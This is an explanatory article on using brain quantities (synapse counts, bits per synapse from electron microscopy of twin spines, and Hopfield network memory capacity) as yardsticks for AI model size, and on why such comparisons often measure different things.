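# Brain storage and state-space estimates as yardsticks for AI

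## What is compared when a model is measured against a brain

A brain anchor is a quantity of the brain, such as its number of synapses (the junctions through which nerve cells pass signals to one another), that people use as a reference point for judging how large or capable an AI system is, or how large it would have to become. Researchers, engineers and forecasters have used the number of synapses, the number of bits each synapse could hold, the number of states a brain could be in, and the number of dimensions along which its activity varies. They usually compare these with the model's number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Estimates of human memory alone run from about 10⁹ bits to over 10¹⁵. Much of this millionfold spread arises because people use the same name for different quantities.

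A typical comparison appears in *Hostages* (Mordecki, 2026), an essay on the future of mathematics. It compares the brain's roughly 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses with the 10¹¹ to 10¹² parameters of the largest artificial networks, and notes that people often liken parameters to synapses. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports a public model slightly above that range, with 2.8 trillion parameters, but 10¹² is still the right order of magnitude. The brain has 100 to 1,000 times that many synapses. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building AI models directly into fixed hardware. One reason it gives for making room for very large models is that human-like intelligence may need far more than 10¹² parameters, since the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses.

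The ratio of 100 to 1,000 holds only if "size" means the number of adjustable connections. DeepSeek lists its V4 Pro model at 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion used for any one token (a word or piece of a word). A brain with 10¹⁴ synapses has about 60 synapses per parameter, or about 2,000 per parameter in use. If size means experience, the model is larger by a factor of 10,000 or more. Mordecki estimates that large models train on around 10¹³ words or tokens, while a person meets 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood.

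Size could also mean file size. At 8 bits per parameter, a model with 10¹² parameters takes up one terabyte. A brain has no natural file size. *On human nanoscale synaptome* calculates the storage needed to describe every synapse in a human brain by multiplying the number of synapses by the storage needed for each one, which depends on how much of the synapse's shape the modeller chooses to record. The result is the size of a description of the brain, not the amount the brain remembers.

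### Neurons, synapses and parameters

When a neuron, or nerve cell, fires, a short electrical pulse runs down a long fibre called the axon and causes the branches at its end to release chemicals that other neurons pick up. The place where this happens is a synapse, and its strength is the size of the effect that an arriving pulse has on the receiving cell. The brain learns in large part through changes that experience makes to these strengths. Strength is hard to measure directly across many synapses, but it correlates strongly with a synapse's physical size, which is visible under an electron microscope. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) relied on this correlation in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*.

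An artificial neural network is loosely based on this. Its units pass numbers to one another, and each connection has a weight that determines how much one unit's output affects the next. Weights make up nearly all of a language model's parameters. An activation is the value a unit computes for the current input, so activations change with every token while the weights stay fixed. Numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each number. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, and an 8-bit weight can take 256. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) likens this to the synapse, whose strength also seems to have a limited number of levels, though neuroscientists dispute how many.

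A synapse and a weight therefore play similar roles, but are otherwise not much alike. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025), the computational neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio calls artificial neurons "caricatures of biological neurons", and the article equates one biological neuron with five to eight layers of artificial units. *More than MACs* (2025), which compares the energy efficiency of brains and chips, treats the release of chemicals at a synapse as one multiplication of two numbers, but calls this "undoubtedly reductive".

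### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Information theory measures any system in the same unit, the bit, so it can be used to compare a model with a brain even though their parts differ. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely alternatives. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* (Timme and Lapish, 2018) explains it as the answer to one yes/no question, such as whether a fair coin came up heads. Choosing among N equally likely alternatives takes log₂ N bits, so choosing among 16 takes 4 bits.

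Where the alternatives are not equally likely, the relevant measure is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify which state a system is in. For a variable X whose states x have probabilities p(x), the formula is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

and two coins show how it behaves:

- Fair coin: ½ × log₂ 2 + ½ × log₂ 2 = 1 bit.
- Coin that lands heads three times in four: ¾ × log₂(4/3) + ¼ × log₂ 4 ≈ 0.81 bits.

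A coin that usually lands heads has as many states as a fair coin but less entropy, because its outcome is easier to guess. Similarly, if most synapses sit at a few common strengths, the average synapse carries fewer bits than the number of possible strengths would suggest.

Bits and states are also easy to confuse. Bartol and colleagues estimated that a synapse has at least 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits, since 2 to the power 4.7 is about 26. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), a paper on how much machine computation a civilisation's energy supply could support, cites this work for "roughly 4.7 distinguishable states per synapse", which would be only 2.2 bits. The error doesn't affect the paper's conclusions, which rest on processing speed rather than storage, but it would distort any storage estimate based on it.

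Another difficulty is that synapse size varies continuously. Timme and Lapish point out that a continuous measurement hardly ever repeats exactly, so the analyst has to sort the values into bins before computing anything, and the choice of bins can change the answer. Any statement about bits per synapse therefore depends on a decision about how much two synapses must differ in size to count as different.

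Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another. Timme and Lapish imagine two coins that each look fair but land the same way up 80% of the time. The first coin has 1 bit of entropy before anyone looks. After an observer sees the second coin, about 0.7 bits remain, so the mutual information is about 0.3 bits.

The relevant measure for memory is how much of the variation in synaptic strengths depends on a person's life. The entropy of those strengths also includes variation from chance and growth. Timme and Lapish list the common unit among the advantages of information theory because it allows direct comparison between, say, two brain regions, with due care for bias. But two figures in bits may still measure different things, just as the height of a house and the length of its driveway are both in metres.

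### Three senses of storage

A one-terabyte hard disk has room for 8 trillion bits. Its owner has set the computer to write everything twice as a backup, so the owner can save and retrieve at most 4 trillion bits. A visitor watches for a month while the owner opens files totalling half a trillion bits, and cannot tell whether the rest of the disk holds anything. Asked how much the disk stores, an engineer could say 8 trillion bits, the owner 4 trillion and the visitor half a trillion, and all three could be right even though the largest figure is sixteen times the smallest.

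Storage figures for brains and models can measure three different quantities. The physical storage bound is the number of bits that the distinguishable states of the hardware could hold, whether or not anything can read them. For brains, electron microscopy provides estimates of this bound. Retrievable capacity is the number of bits that a network can store by its learning rule and recover through its own activity. For brains, these estimates come mostly from mathematical models of memory. Demonstrated memory is the number of bits that a person or model has retained, as shown by performance. Psychologists measure it by testing people.

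*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia*, a theoretical study of how networks store memories, explains why the physical bound should be kept separate from the retrievable capacity. The logarithm of the number of possible states of a synapse gives an upper bound, which an ideal observer who could inspect every synapse directly would reach. A brain has to recover a memory through neurons firing, over noisy connections that many other memories share, so the retrievable capacity can be far less than the bound. According to the study, a network that learns only by changing the strengths of its existing synapses stores less than one bit per synapse, even if each synapse could take infinitely many strengths.

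For any one system, demonstrated memory cannot exceed retrievable capacity, and retrievable capacity cannot exceed the physical bound. A low figure from a memory test therefore does not refute a high figure from microscopy. This ordering holds only if all the figures cover the same tissue and the same features of it. The study of structural plasticity also counts the information in which of many possible neurons a synapse connects to, which a bound covering only synaptic strengths leaves out.

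In language models, too, the physical storage limit differs from the amount that can be memorized. The physical limit depends on numerical precision. At 4 to 8 bits each, DeepSeek's 1.6 trillion parameters could hold roughly 6 to 13 trillion bits. The amount a model can memorize has to be measured experimentally, and *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) puts it at about 3.6 bits per parameter for the models tested. Raising the precision increased the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so the extra bits in each parameter mostly did not add to what the models could memorize.

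### What the connections hold and what is active

All of these senses, as usually applied, concern information in the connections. Brains and models also hold information in their current activity. Wright and colleagues describe a chip from the startup Taalas that has the weights of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, permanently wired into it at the factory. The chip still has to hold and move activations, including the key-value cache, a running record of the text so far. Every conversation uses the same weights, but the cache fills up during one conversation and is of no use to the next. DeepSeek's V4 models accept up to a million tokens at once, enough for several novels, and a model can answer questions about a novel in its input without any change to its parameters.

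Synaptic strengths in a brain correspond roughly to a model's weights, and the firing of neurons to its activations. The division is less clean in a brain, partly because it keeps learning while in use. Quanta Magazine also describes neuromodulators, slower-acting chemical signals that adapt the brain to new situations over seconds to minutes and have no obvious counterpart in an artificial network. Even so, an estimate of how much information the synapses store does not indicate how much passes through the brain's activity each second, or vice versa.

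Some anchors use state space or effective dimensionality instead of bits. A system's state space is the set of all configurations it could be in. Its effective dimensionality is the number of independent directions along which its activity varies appreciably, by some stated measure.

### Three tests of a valid anchor

A brain estimate can support a conclusion about an AI system only if it meets three conditions. The brain estimate and the model figure must measure the same quantity. The brain estimate must be accurate enough for the conclusion. And evidence must link the quantity to the property being inferred, such as storage capacity, memorization of training examples or capability at some task.

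The argument about synapses and parameters has trouble meeting the requirement that both be measured in a common quantity. Wright and colleagues recognize that a synapse is not a parameter. To allow for the greater complexity of biological neurons, they raise the number of parameters that human-level intelligence may require from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, "or perhaps even" 10¹⁸ or 10²¹. No measured conversion rate supports these adjustments, and the highest adjusted figure is a million times the lowest. The whole-brain count also includes circuits that regulate body temperature and blood pressure, functions that a language model does not need.

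Neuroscientists know the number of neurons in the human brain fairly well, but the number of synapses is harder to estimate. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, gives an average of 86 billion neurons, with 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, although three separate studies of the cortex arrived at averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion and found that individuals differ by 100% or more. One cortical neuron of the common pyramidal type can form around 30,000 synapses, according to *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches*, and any error in the average per neuron is multiplied by billions of neurons in the total. Because a synapse joins two neurons, a careless count can also include each synapse twice and double the total. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* estimates 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses. It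 also cites a website that gives the familiar range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ with no source or explanation.

The tenfold uncertainty in the brain's synapse count matters for some comparisons but not others. The brain has more synapses than Kimi K3 has parameters even at the low estimate of 100 trillion, which is about 36 times the model's 2.8 trillion. But *More than MACs* estimates the brain's efficiency at 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per second per watt, and that entire range comes from uncertainty about whether the brain has 100 trillion or 1,000 trillion synapses. The uncertainty would matter equally for predicting the year when models will have as many parameters as the brain has synapses.

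The link between quantity and property is the requirement that people most often take for granted, though it does hold in some cases. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the undisclosed parameter counts of commercial models from the number of facts they know. Experiments support this method, including a 2024 study by Lu and colleagues in which the number of facts a model could store grew in proportion to its size. For other abilities the link is weaker. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has more than five times as many parameters as V4 Flash. With both at their highest reasoning effort, Pro scored 57.9% on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of short factual questions, and Flash scored 34.1%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 90.1% and 88.1%. Scores that high leave little room for a gap, but the two were also close on the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, at 37.7%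 and 34.8%. One pair of models from one company cannot establish a rule, but it does show how parameter count can be a decent guide to how many facts a model knows without being a good guide to how well it reasons.

A synapse count of 10¹⁴ is enough to establish that a brain has many more connections than a current model has parameters. Concluding that 10¹² parameters are too few for human-level intelligence would also require evidence that the number of connections governs intelligence in both brains and models, and at a similar rate. Wright and colleagues do not offer this evidence, and they say they do not know whether future AI will need such large models. Their argument is a reasonable case for hardware engineers to leave room for growth, but it cannot serve as an estimate of how many parameters human-level intelligence requires.

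## Electron microscopy: how many bits a synapse could hold

The largest estimates of human memory come from multiplying the number of synapses in a brain by the number of bits each could hold. The estimate of bits per synapse comes from electron microscopy. Researchers cut brain tissue into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice and reconstruct the cells in three dimensions to measure every synapse in the block. These measurements give a physical bound on how much the synapses could store.

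The number of bits a synapse could hold depends on how widely synapses range in size and how precisely the brain sets each synapse's size. Similarly, a volume knob that runs from 0 to 100 has far fewer usable settings if it slips by up to 10 after each adjustment than if it slips by 1. The range of sizes is easy to measure from a set of images. Precision is harder to measure because an image shows a synapse's actual size but not the size its history should have produced.

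### Twin synapses in the rat hippocampus

Bartol and colleagues got around this problem by comparing pairs of synapses that should match. A neuron receives most of its signals on branches called dendrites, which in many neurons carry thousands of small knobs called spines. Each spine has a thin neck and a rounded head, where the synapse sits. Sometimes a single axon forms synapses on two spines of the same dendrite. Both synapses receive the same pulses and sit on the same stretch of dendrite, so the brain should have adjusted them alike, whatever rule it uses. Any remaining difference in size measures how imprecise the adjustment is.

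The team reconstructed a block of tissue from CA1, a region of the hippocampus, which helps form memories of facts and events. The block came from an adult rat and measured 6 × 6 × 5 micrometres, less than a millionth of a cubic millimetre. It contained 449 synapses, and 287 spines lay entirely inside it. These included 10 usable twin pairs, and tissue from two other rats supplied 7 more.

For each pair, the team calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the two head volumes divided by their average. The median over the 17 pairs was 0.083, or about 8%. Small pairs matched as closely as large ones, although head volumes ranged 60-fold. Measurement error can explain little of the difference within pairs, since two people measured each spine in the main block twice and the median error was about 1%.

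Spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites resembled each other no more than random pairs did. In 127 such pairs, the variation was 0.39. The team calculated that 17 random pairs would match as closely as the twins only once in 5,000 draws. That is strong evidence that twins match, but 17 pairs are few for estimating how closely, and every later step depends on that estimate. The team also left out a cluster of three synapses on a single swelling of an axon, in which the middle spine was larger than its neighbours, but judged that including it would change little.

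### How 8% becomes 4.7 bits

To count the distinguishable sizes, Bartol and colleagues imagined a row of Gaussian (bell-shaped) curves covering the whole 60-fold range. Each curve represents one intended size, with a standard deviation of 8.3% of its mean, and each overlaps its neighbour by 31%. The number of curves that fit is

N = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) = 26.3

In a Gaussian distribution, 69% of values lie within 1.015 standard deviations of the mean. Each size is therefore about 17% larger than the one before, and 26.3 such steps compound to a 60-fold increase. Since log₂ 26.3 is 4.7, a synapse could hold 4.7 bits. Until then, many researchers had treated a synapse as a 1-bit switch.

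The team called 26 a minimum because reconstruction errors make twins look less alike than they are. But the choice of overlap can also raise or lower the estimate. Two further calculations, neither in the paper, show by how much.

Bartol and colleagues chose an overlap of 31% so that an ideal observer would assign a spine to the correct curve 69% of the time, a common threshold in experiments on perception. But with two equal Gaussian curves that overlap by 31%, the observer would be right about 84% of the time. The observer does best by drawing a line halfway between the two means, which leaves only half of the overlap, or 15.5%, on the wrong side. For the observer to be right 69% of the time, the means need to be only one standard deviation apart, not two. That spacing gives log 60 / log 1.083, or about 51 sizes and 5.7 bits.

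The other calculation replaces the count of sizes with mutual information. Neighbouring curves overlap, so an observer will sometimes mistake one size for the next, and each mistake loses information that the count still includes. Suppose that the intended sizes are spread evenly over the logarithmic range, and that Gaussian noise of 0.083 blurs each one. The mutual information between the intended size and the actual size is then

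log₂(ln 60 / (0.083 × √(2πe))) = log₂(4.09 / 0.343) ≈ 3.6 bits

A capacity of 3.6 bits is equivalent to about 12 sizes that can be told apart without error. The same 17 pairs can give 3.6, 4.7 or 5.7 bits, depending on the definition. The 3.6-bit figure is closest to what people usually mean by storage, although it would be lower if real synapses cluster at certain sizes.

### A second analysis of the same tissue

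Three members of the original team studied the same block again in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024). They sorted the spines into bins instead of using overlapping curves. The first bin holds the smallest spine and every spine whose size differs from it by no more than the typical mismatch between twins. The next bin starts at the smallest spine left over, and so on up to the largest. The 288 spines in this analysis filled 24 bins.

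If all 24 bins were equally full, a synapse would carry log₂ 24, or 4.59 bits. They were unevenly filled, so the actual entropy was 4.1 bits. The team treats these figures as upper and lower bounds on storage. The standard errors are ± 5.4 on the number of sizes, ± 0.37 bits on the upper bound and ± 0.39 bits on the lower, which is too much error to distinguish 4.1 bits from 4.7.

The new binning method is less sensitive to unusual spines. When the team added one very large spine from an older dataset, the binning method's count rose from 24 sizes to 25. The count from the method of overlapping curves jumped to 39, because that method filled the gap below the new spine with sizes that no spine in the sample had.

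The two analyses also differ on the twins. Samavat and colleagues used only the 10 pairs from the block and found a median variation of 0.12 ± 0.046, whereas Bartol and colleagues found 0.083. Much of this difference may come from how they calculated the standard deviation. Samavat and colleagues used the version corrected for small samples, which for two values is √2 times the uncorrected one. Bartol and colleagues do not state which version they used, but 0.083 × √2 is 0.117, which rounds to 0.12.

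Confusable sizes remain a problem after binning. Each bin is as wide as the median mismatch between twins, so half of the twin pairs differ by more than a bin's width. The twins in at least half of the pairs must therefore fall into different bins. The method counts these twins as holding different values, even though twins are used to measure precision because they share a history.

The median also understates the noise. If the noise is Gaussian, the median mismatch is only about two-thirds of the standard deviation, so a median of 0.12 implies a standard deviation of about 0.18. Using 0.18 in the mutual information calculation above lowers the result from 3.6 bits to about 2.5. So 4.7 bits looks more like a generous estimate for CA1 than a minimum, at least if "bits" means information about a synapse's history.

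### Other regions and other mammals

The estimate is much lower for the dentate gyrus, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus. In *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) applied the binning method there and found only 5 or 6 distinguishable sizes and 2 bits per synapse. Twins there vary by about 0.6, compared with 0.1 in CA1. The researchers suggest that dentate cells are less active, so their twins would have less shared history.

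The researchers also stimulated the dentate gyrus on one side of the brain with bursts of current to produce long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses that neuroscientists use as a model of learning. On that side, the estimate had risen to 3.0 bits per synapse after 30 minutes and was 2.7 after two hours, so it can evidently change within an hour. The rise reflects a wider range of synapse sizes and a slightly closer match between the twins. It doesn't measure new memories, since the rats learned nothing from the stimulation.

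Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, gathered published spine measurements from mice, rats, rabbits, echidnas, cats, macaques, dolphins and humans. They used spine volumes and surface areas to calculate 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine, or roughly 4 to 10 distinguishable states. For spine volume in the rat hippocampus, they obtained 2.7 to 2.8 bits.

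Karbowski and Urban's figures are lower mainly because they defined precision differently. Most of the published data gave only averages and standard deviations, with no twins, so they derived the precision from theory. A spine's internal scaffold is made of chains of a protein called actin, which randomly gain and lose units 7 nanometres across. They estimated how much this should make a spine's volume fluctuate and took that as the smallest meaningful difference. For an average volume of 0.1 cubic micrometres, their formula gives a step of 0.033 cubic micrometres, a third of the average, whereas Bartol and colleagues' sizes are 17% apart. Karbowski and Urban's step is also the same width for small and large spines. As a result, many small spines that differ twofold or more in volume count as the same size.

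This makes their result sensitive to an assumption that nobody has checked against twins. In their formula, halving the noise adds exactly 1 bit. The wide coverage is still useful because it shows that the spread of spine sizes is broadly similar across mammals, including humans, though it does not show that the precision is similar.

Their data also illustrate the difference between entropy and memory. Spine length had 4 to 5 bits of entropy, more than spine volume. But when Bartol and colleagues compared twin spines, the lengths of their necks, which make up much of a spine's length, did not match well. If two synapses with the same history end up with spines of different lengths, most of those bits record something other than that history.

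Data from the cortex are a bigger challenge to the 4.7-bit figure. In *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022) mapped a block of mouse visual cortex measuring 250 × 140 × 90 micrometres. Among the connections between pyramidal cells in one layer, they found 160 that consisted of exactly two synapses. Spine volumes fell into two overlapping groups, small and large, with continuous variation inside each group. The two synapses of a connection tended to belong to the same group, but within that group the exact size of one barely predicted the exact size of the other.

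Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest that activity may switch synapses between the two groups, while the finer variation may come mostly from spontaneous fluctuation. If so, a synapse's history determines at most which group it belongs to. They assigned 77% of the synapses to the small group and 23% to the large one, which gives an entropy of 0.78 bits, about a sixth of 4.7 bits.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because the CA1 twins were within a few micrometres of each other on one dendrite, while the paired synapses in the cortex were typically 46 micrometres apart and often on different branches, where local conditions could have differed. Samavat and colleagues make this point in their study of the dentate gyrus, and expect that closely spaced twins in the visual cortex would show more than 1 bit. The two groups of synapses were also visible only in connections between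 this one type of cell, and disappeared when Dorkenwald and colleagues included a wider range of cortical synapses. Even so, a person's cortex has far more synapses than CA1, so a low cortical figure would reduce a whole-brain estimate more than a high CA1 figure would raise it.

*Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* (2025) reports synapse sizes in the human entorhinal cortex, a region that connects the hippocampus with the rest of the cortex. Excitatory synapses, which make the receiving cell more likely to fire, averaged about 0.12 square micrometres in area, and inhibitory synapses, which make it less likely to fire, averaged about 0.07. The areas follow the same kind of skewed distribution as in rodents. These measurements show how much synapse size varies in a human brain, but they do not yet settle how many bits a synapse could hold, because that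 also depends on how precisely its size is set.

Human synapses may also work differently from rat synapses. *Human pyramidal to interneuron synapses are mediated by multi-vesicular release* (Molnár, Rózsa and colleagues, 2016) compared the synapses that pyramidal cells form on a type of inhibitory neuron in both species. Each contact had about 6.2 sites for releasing chemicals in humans and 1.6 in rats. Bartol and colleagues measured a different kind of synapse, on dendritic spines, but this fourfold difference is a reason for caution about applying their rat figure to people.

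### What size leaves out

All of these estimates use spine size as a stand-in for synaptic strength, and the evidence for doing so is good on average. *Geometry and the Organizational Principle of Spine Synapses along a Dendrite* reports correlations of 0.80 to 0.89 between the volume of a spine's head and the area of its synapse in the hippocampus and cortex, but only 0.42 in the cerebellum. The same study found that larger heads produced larger currents in the cell body. It also found that the spine's neck weakens the voltage on its way there, so two spines with identical heads can have different effects.

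How reliably a synapse releases its chemicals matters too. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers*, a study of cat visual cortex, discusses earlier recordings from pairs of rat neurons, in which the size of the response varied 20-fold between pairs. Simulations attributed most of this variation to differences in the probability of release. Larger synapses tend to release more reliably, so size captures part of the variation, but according to the study, the link between size and strength in cat cortex is still poorly understood.

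Unreliable release also limits how quickly a synapse can use precise strengths. At many synapses, most arriving pulses trigger no release. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many pulses a synapse would have to average over for its size to settle to within 8.3%, if random release were the only source of noise. For a release probability p, the number is (1 − p) / (p × 0.083²).

| Probability of release | Pulses needed | Time at 1 pulse per second | Time at 25 pulses per second |
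|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,306 | 21.8 minutes | 52.2 seconds |
| 0.2 | 581 | 9.7 minutes | 23.2 seconds |
| 0.5 | 145 | 2.4 minutes | 5.8 seconds |

Other sources of noise would make these times longer. The team points out that chemical reactions inside spines add up signals over minutes to hours, so a synapse could plausibly reach this precision when it stores information.

The same arithmetic applies to retrieval, where a synapse's strength has to be worked out from its effects, but retrieval can be fast, since people can recognize a face in under a second. If a synapse with a release probability of 0.2 receives 25 pulses in one second, its strength can be estimated only to within about 40%, which is far too coarse to separate sizes 17% apart. The brain may get around this by combining many synapses, but then the precision belongs to the group, so multiplying 4.7 bits by the number of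 synapses overstates what the brain can read in that time.

The review *Glutamatergic Dysfunction and Synaptic Ultrastructural Alterations in Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder* describes substantial spontaneous changes in synapse size and treats them as a challenge to the idea that individual synapses are stable traces of memory. Larger synapses survive longer regardless of activity. Karbowski and Urban note that small spines can vanish within days, while large ones can last for months or years.

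Electron microscopy cannot show how individual synapses change over time, because it captures a single moment in dead tissue. Repeating the measurement on other brains at other ages may not help either. Karbowski and Urban found that the distributions of spine length and head diameter in the human hippocampus look much the same from age 2 to age 71. The entropy of a population of synapses can stay constant for decades while individual synapses come and go, just as the distribution of heights in a city can stay constant while residents leave and others replace them.

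### From one synapse to a whole brain

Researchers usually estimate the number of synapses in a brain by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron. The usual figure of 86 billion neurons is itself less certain than it looks. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traces it to a 2009 study of four men's brains. With so few brains, the 95% confidence interval for the average count of 86.1 billion runs from 73 to 99 billion.

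The only other whole-brain count Goriely could find used the same technique on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84. It averaged 67.3 billion neurons, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. This does not overlap the men's interval, and none of the explanations Goriely considers is convincing. The men's brains were heavier, for instance, but weight and neuron count showed no clear relationship among the women's brains. The technique also identifies neurons by a marker protein that some types of neuron lack. Goriely concludes that nobody really knows the number. For a storage estimate, however, 61 and 99 billion differ by a factor of only 1.6.

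The number of synapses per neuron matters much more. *On human nanoscale synaptome* considers 1,000, 10,000 and 30,000 synapses per neuron, and 30 to 138 billion neurons. Multiplying the lowest values and halving the product to avoid double counting gives 1.5 × 10¹³ synapses. The highest values give 2.1 × 10¹⁵, about 140 times as many. Halving is correct only if the figure per neuron includes both the synapses where the neuron sends signals and those where it receives them, which popular sources rarely specify.

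Counting synapses in a known volume avoids this problem but raises others. NeuronUP's *The most detailed map of the human brain* describes a reconstruction of about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex from an epilepsy surgery patient, in which software detected nearly 150 million synapses. The mouse block of Dorkenwald and colleagues had 3.2 million in 0.00315 cubic millimetres, or about a billion per cubic millimetre. Karbowski and Urban assume 500 million per cubic millimetre for mammals in general. In a cortex of 500 cubic centimetres, roughly the size of a human's, the density in the patient's tissue would give 75 trillion synapses, and Karbowski and Urban's figure would give 250 trillion. This threefold gap mostly reflects how little human tissue anyone has counted, since software can miss synapses and a single fragment may not be typical.

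The table below multiplies three synapse counts by four of the figures for bits per synapse. The middle count is the upper end of AI Impacts' estimate, and the other two are the ends of the familiar range.

| Bits per synapse | 10¹⁴ synapses | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses | 10¹⁵ synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 (small or large, mouse cortex) | 0.8 × 10¹⁴ bits | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ bits | 0.8 × 10¹⁵ bits |
| 1.9 (Karbowski and Urban, lowest) | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ bits | 6.1 × 10¹⁴ bits | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ bits |
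| 3.6 (mutual information, rat CA1) | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ bits | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bits | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits |
| 4.7 (Bartol and colleagues) | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ bits | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ bits |

The totals differ by a factor of about 60. The number of synapses accounts for a factor of 10 and the number of bits per synapse for a factor of 6, so measuring the bits more accurately would still leave most of the uncertainty.

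Some published totals are higher than any in the table. ZME Science's *Human brain can store 10 times more information than previously thought* gives 4.1 to 4.6 bits per synapse and a brain capacity of at least a petabyte (8 × 10¹⁵ bits). Even at 4.6 bits per synapse, a petabyte would require 1.7 × 10¹⁵ synapses. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* gives a count of 100 trillion synapses, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each. At 4.7 bits per synapse, that many synapses could store about 59 terabytes, a seventeenth of a petabyte.

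The multiplication also applies one figure to every synapse in the brain. Bartol and colleagues measured excitatory synapses on spines and left out the 20 synapses in their block that were directly on the shaft of a dendrite. Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, where spines are unusually uniform in size. Karbowski and Urban found that the entropy of their volumes and areas is only 35% to 45% of the maximum, compared with 90% or more in most of the cortex and hippocampus. The product also leaves out anything the brain stores in its pattern of wiring or outside its synapses, which would add to the total.

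Finally, bits can be added across synapses only if the synapses' sizes are independent. Twins violate this condition, because the size of one mostly predicts the size of the other. Only about 20 of the 287 spines in the rat block were twins, so twins alone would reduce the total very little. But if one experience adjusts thousands of synapses together, their sizes will also be correlated, and the brain will hold fewer bits than the sum across its synapses.

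## Memory theory: how much a network can store and get back

A neuron adds up the effects of thousands of synapses at once, so information that counts towards the physical bound can get lost in the sum. Theorists estimate the retrievable capacity by specifying a network, a learning rule and a kind of memory, then calculating how many memories the network can recover. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2024) finds that the number of patterns the connections can hold grows faster than linearly with network size, while the number the network can retrieve grows only linearly. The paper attributes this gap to information lost during retrieval, and treats its higher figure as an upper bound on practical capacity.

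### The Hopfield network

The standard example is a model that the physicist John Hopfield published in 1982. It has N neurons, each connected to all the others and each in one of two states, +1 (firing) or −1 (silent). A memory is a pattern of N such states. To store one, the network follows Hebb's rule, which raises the weight between two neurons that are in the same state and lowers it between two that differ. After P patterns, the weight between neurons i and j is

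w_ij = x_i(1) x_j(1) + x_i(2) x_j(2) + … + x_i(P) x_j(P)

where x_i(1) is the state of neuron i in pattern 1, and so on. To retrieve a memory, an experimenter sets the neurons to a damaged or incomplete copy of it. Each neuron then adds up its weighted inputs and switches to +1 if the total is positive or −1 if it is negative. If retrieval works, the network settles into the complete pattern.

Retrieval fails when stored patterns interfere with each other. When the network is in pattern 1, that pattern pushes each neuron's total input in the right direction by about N. The other patterns push it in random directions, with a standard deviation of about √(PN), so the ratio of signal to noise is √(N/P). Each additional pattern adds noise but leaves the signal unchanged. At P = 0.138N the ratio is 2.7, and noise puts about 4 neurons in 1,000 into the wrong state. Those errors weaken the signal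 for the other neurons, and with slightly more patterns they multiply until the memory is lost. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky calculated this threshold in 1985. *Dynamic Capacity Estimation in Hopfield Networks* (2017) explains that the network keeps nearly all of its random patterns below the threshold and loses nearly all of them above it.

A Hopfield network of 10,000 neurons has about 10⁸ connections and can store about 1,380 patterns of 10,000 bits each. That is 13.8 million bits in total, or 0.14 bits per connection. The weights are the same in both directions, so counting each pair of neurons as one connection would double this to 0.28.

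Measuring these weights the way microscopists measure spines would give a much higher figure. Each weight is a sum of 1,380 terms of +1 or −1, so it has a standard deviation of 37 and an entropy of about 6.3 bits. Multiplying by 10⁸ connections gives 630 million bits, about 45 times what the patterns contain. This overcounts because the weights are not independent. Anyone who knew the 1,380 patterns could calculate every weight, so all the weights together cannot hold more than the 13.8 million bits in the patterns.

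Capacity also depends on how accurate recall must be. The threshold of 0.138N allows for a few wrong neurons in each recalled pattern. If every pattern must be recalled perfectly, the limit drops to N/(4 ln N), according to *Robust exponential memory in Hopfield networks* (2014). For 10,000 neurons, that is 271 patterns, or 0.03 bits per connection, and the number of bits per connection keeps falling as the network grows.

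Real memories are not random, and *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024), a review, points out that patterns that resemble each other contain less information each, so more of them could fit into the same network. Hebb's rule has trouble exploiting this. The pseudo-inverse rule removes the interference between patterns and can store N patterns without errors in a network of N neurons, which is 1 bit per connection if the patterns are random. But it calculates the weights from correlations across all the patterns, so it needs them all at once.

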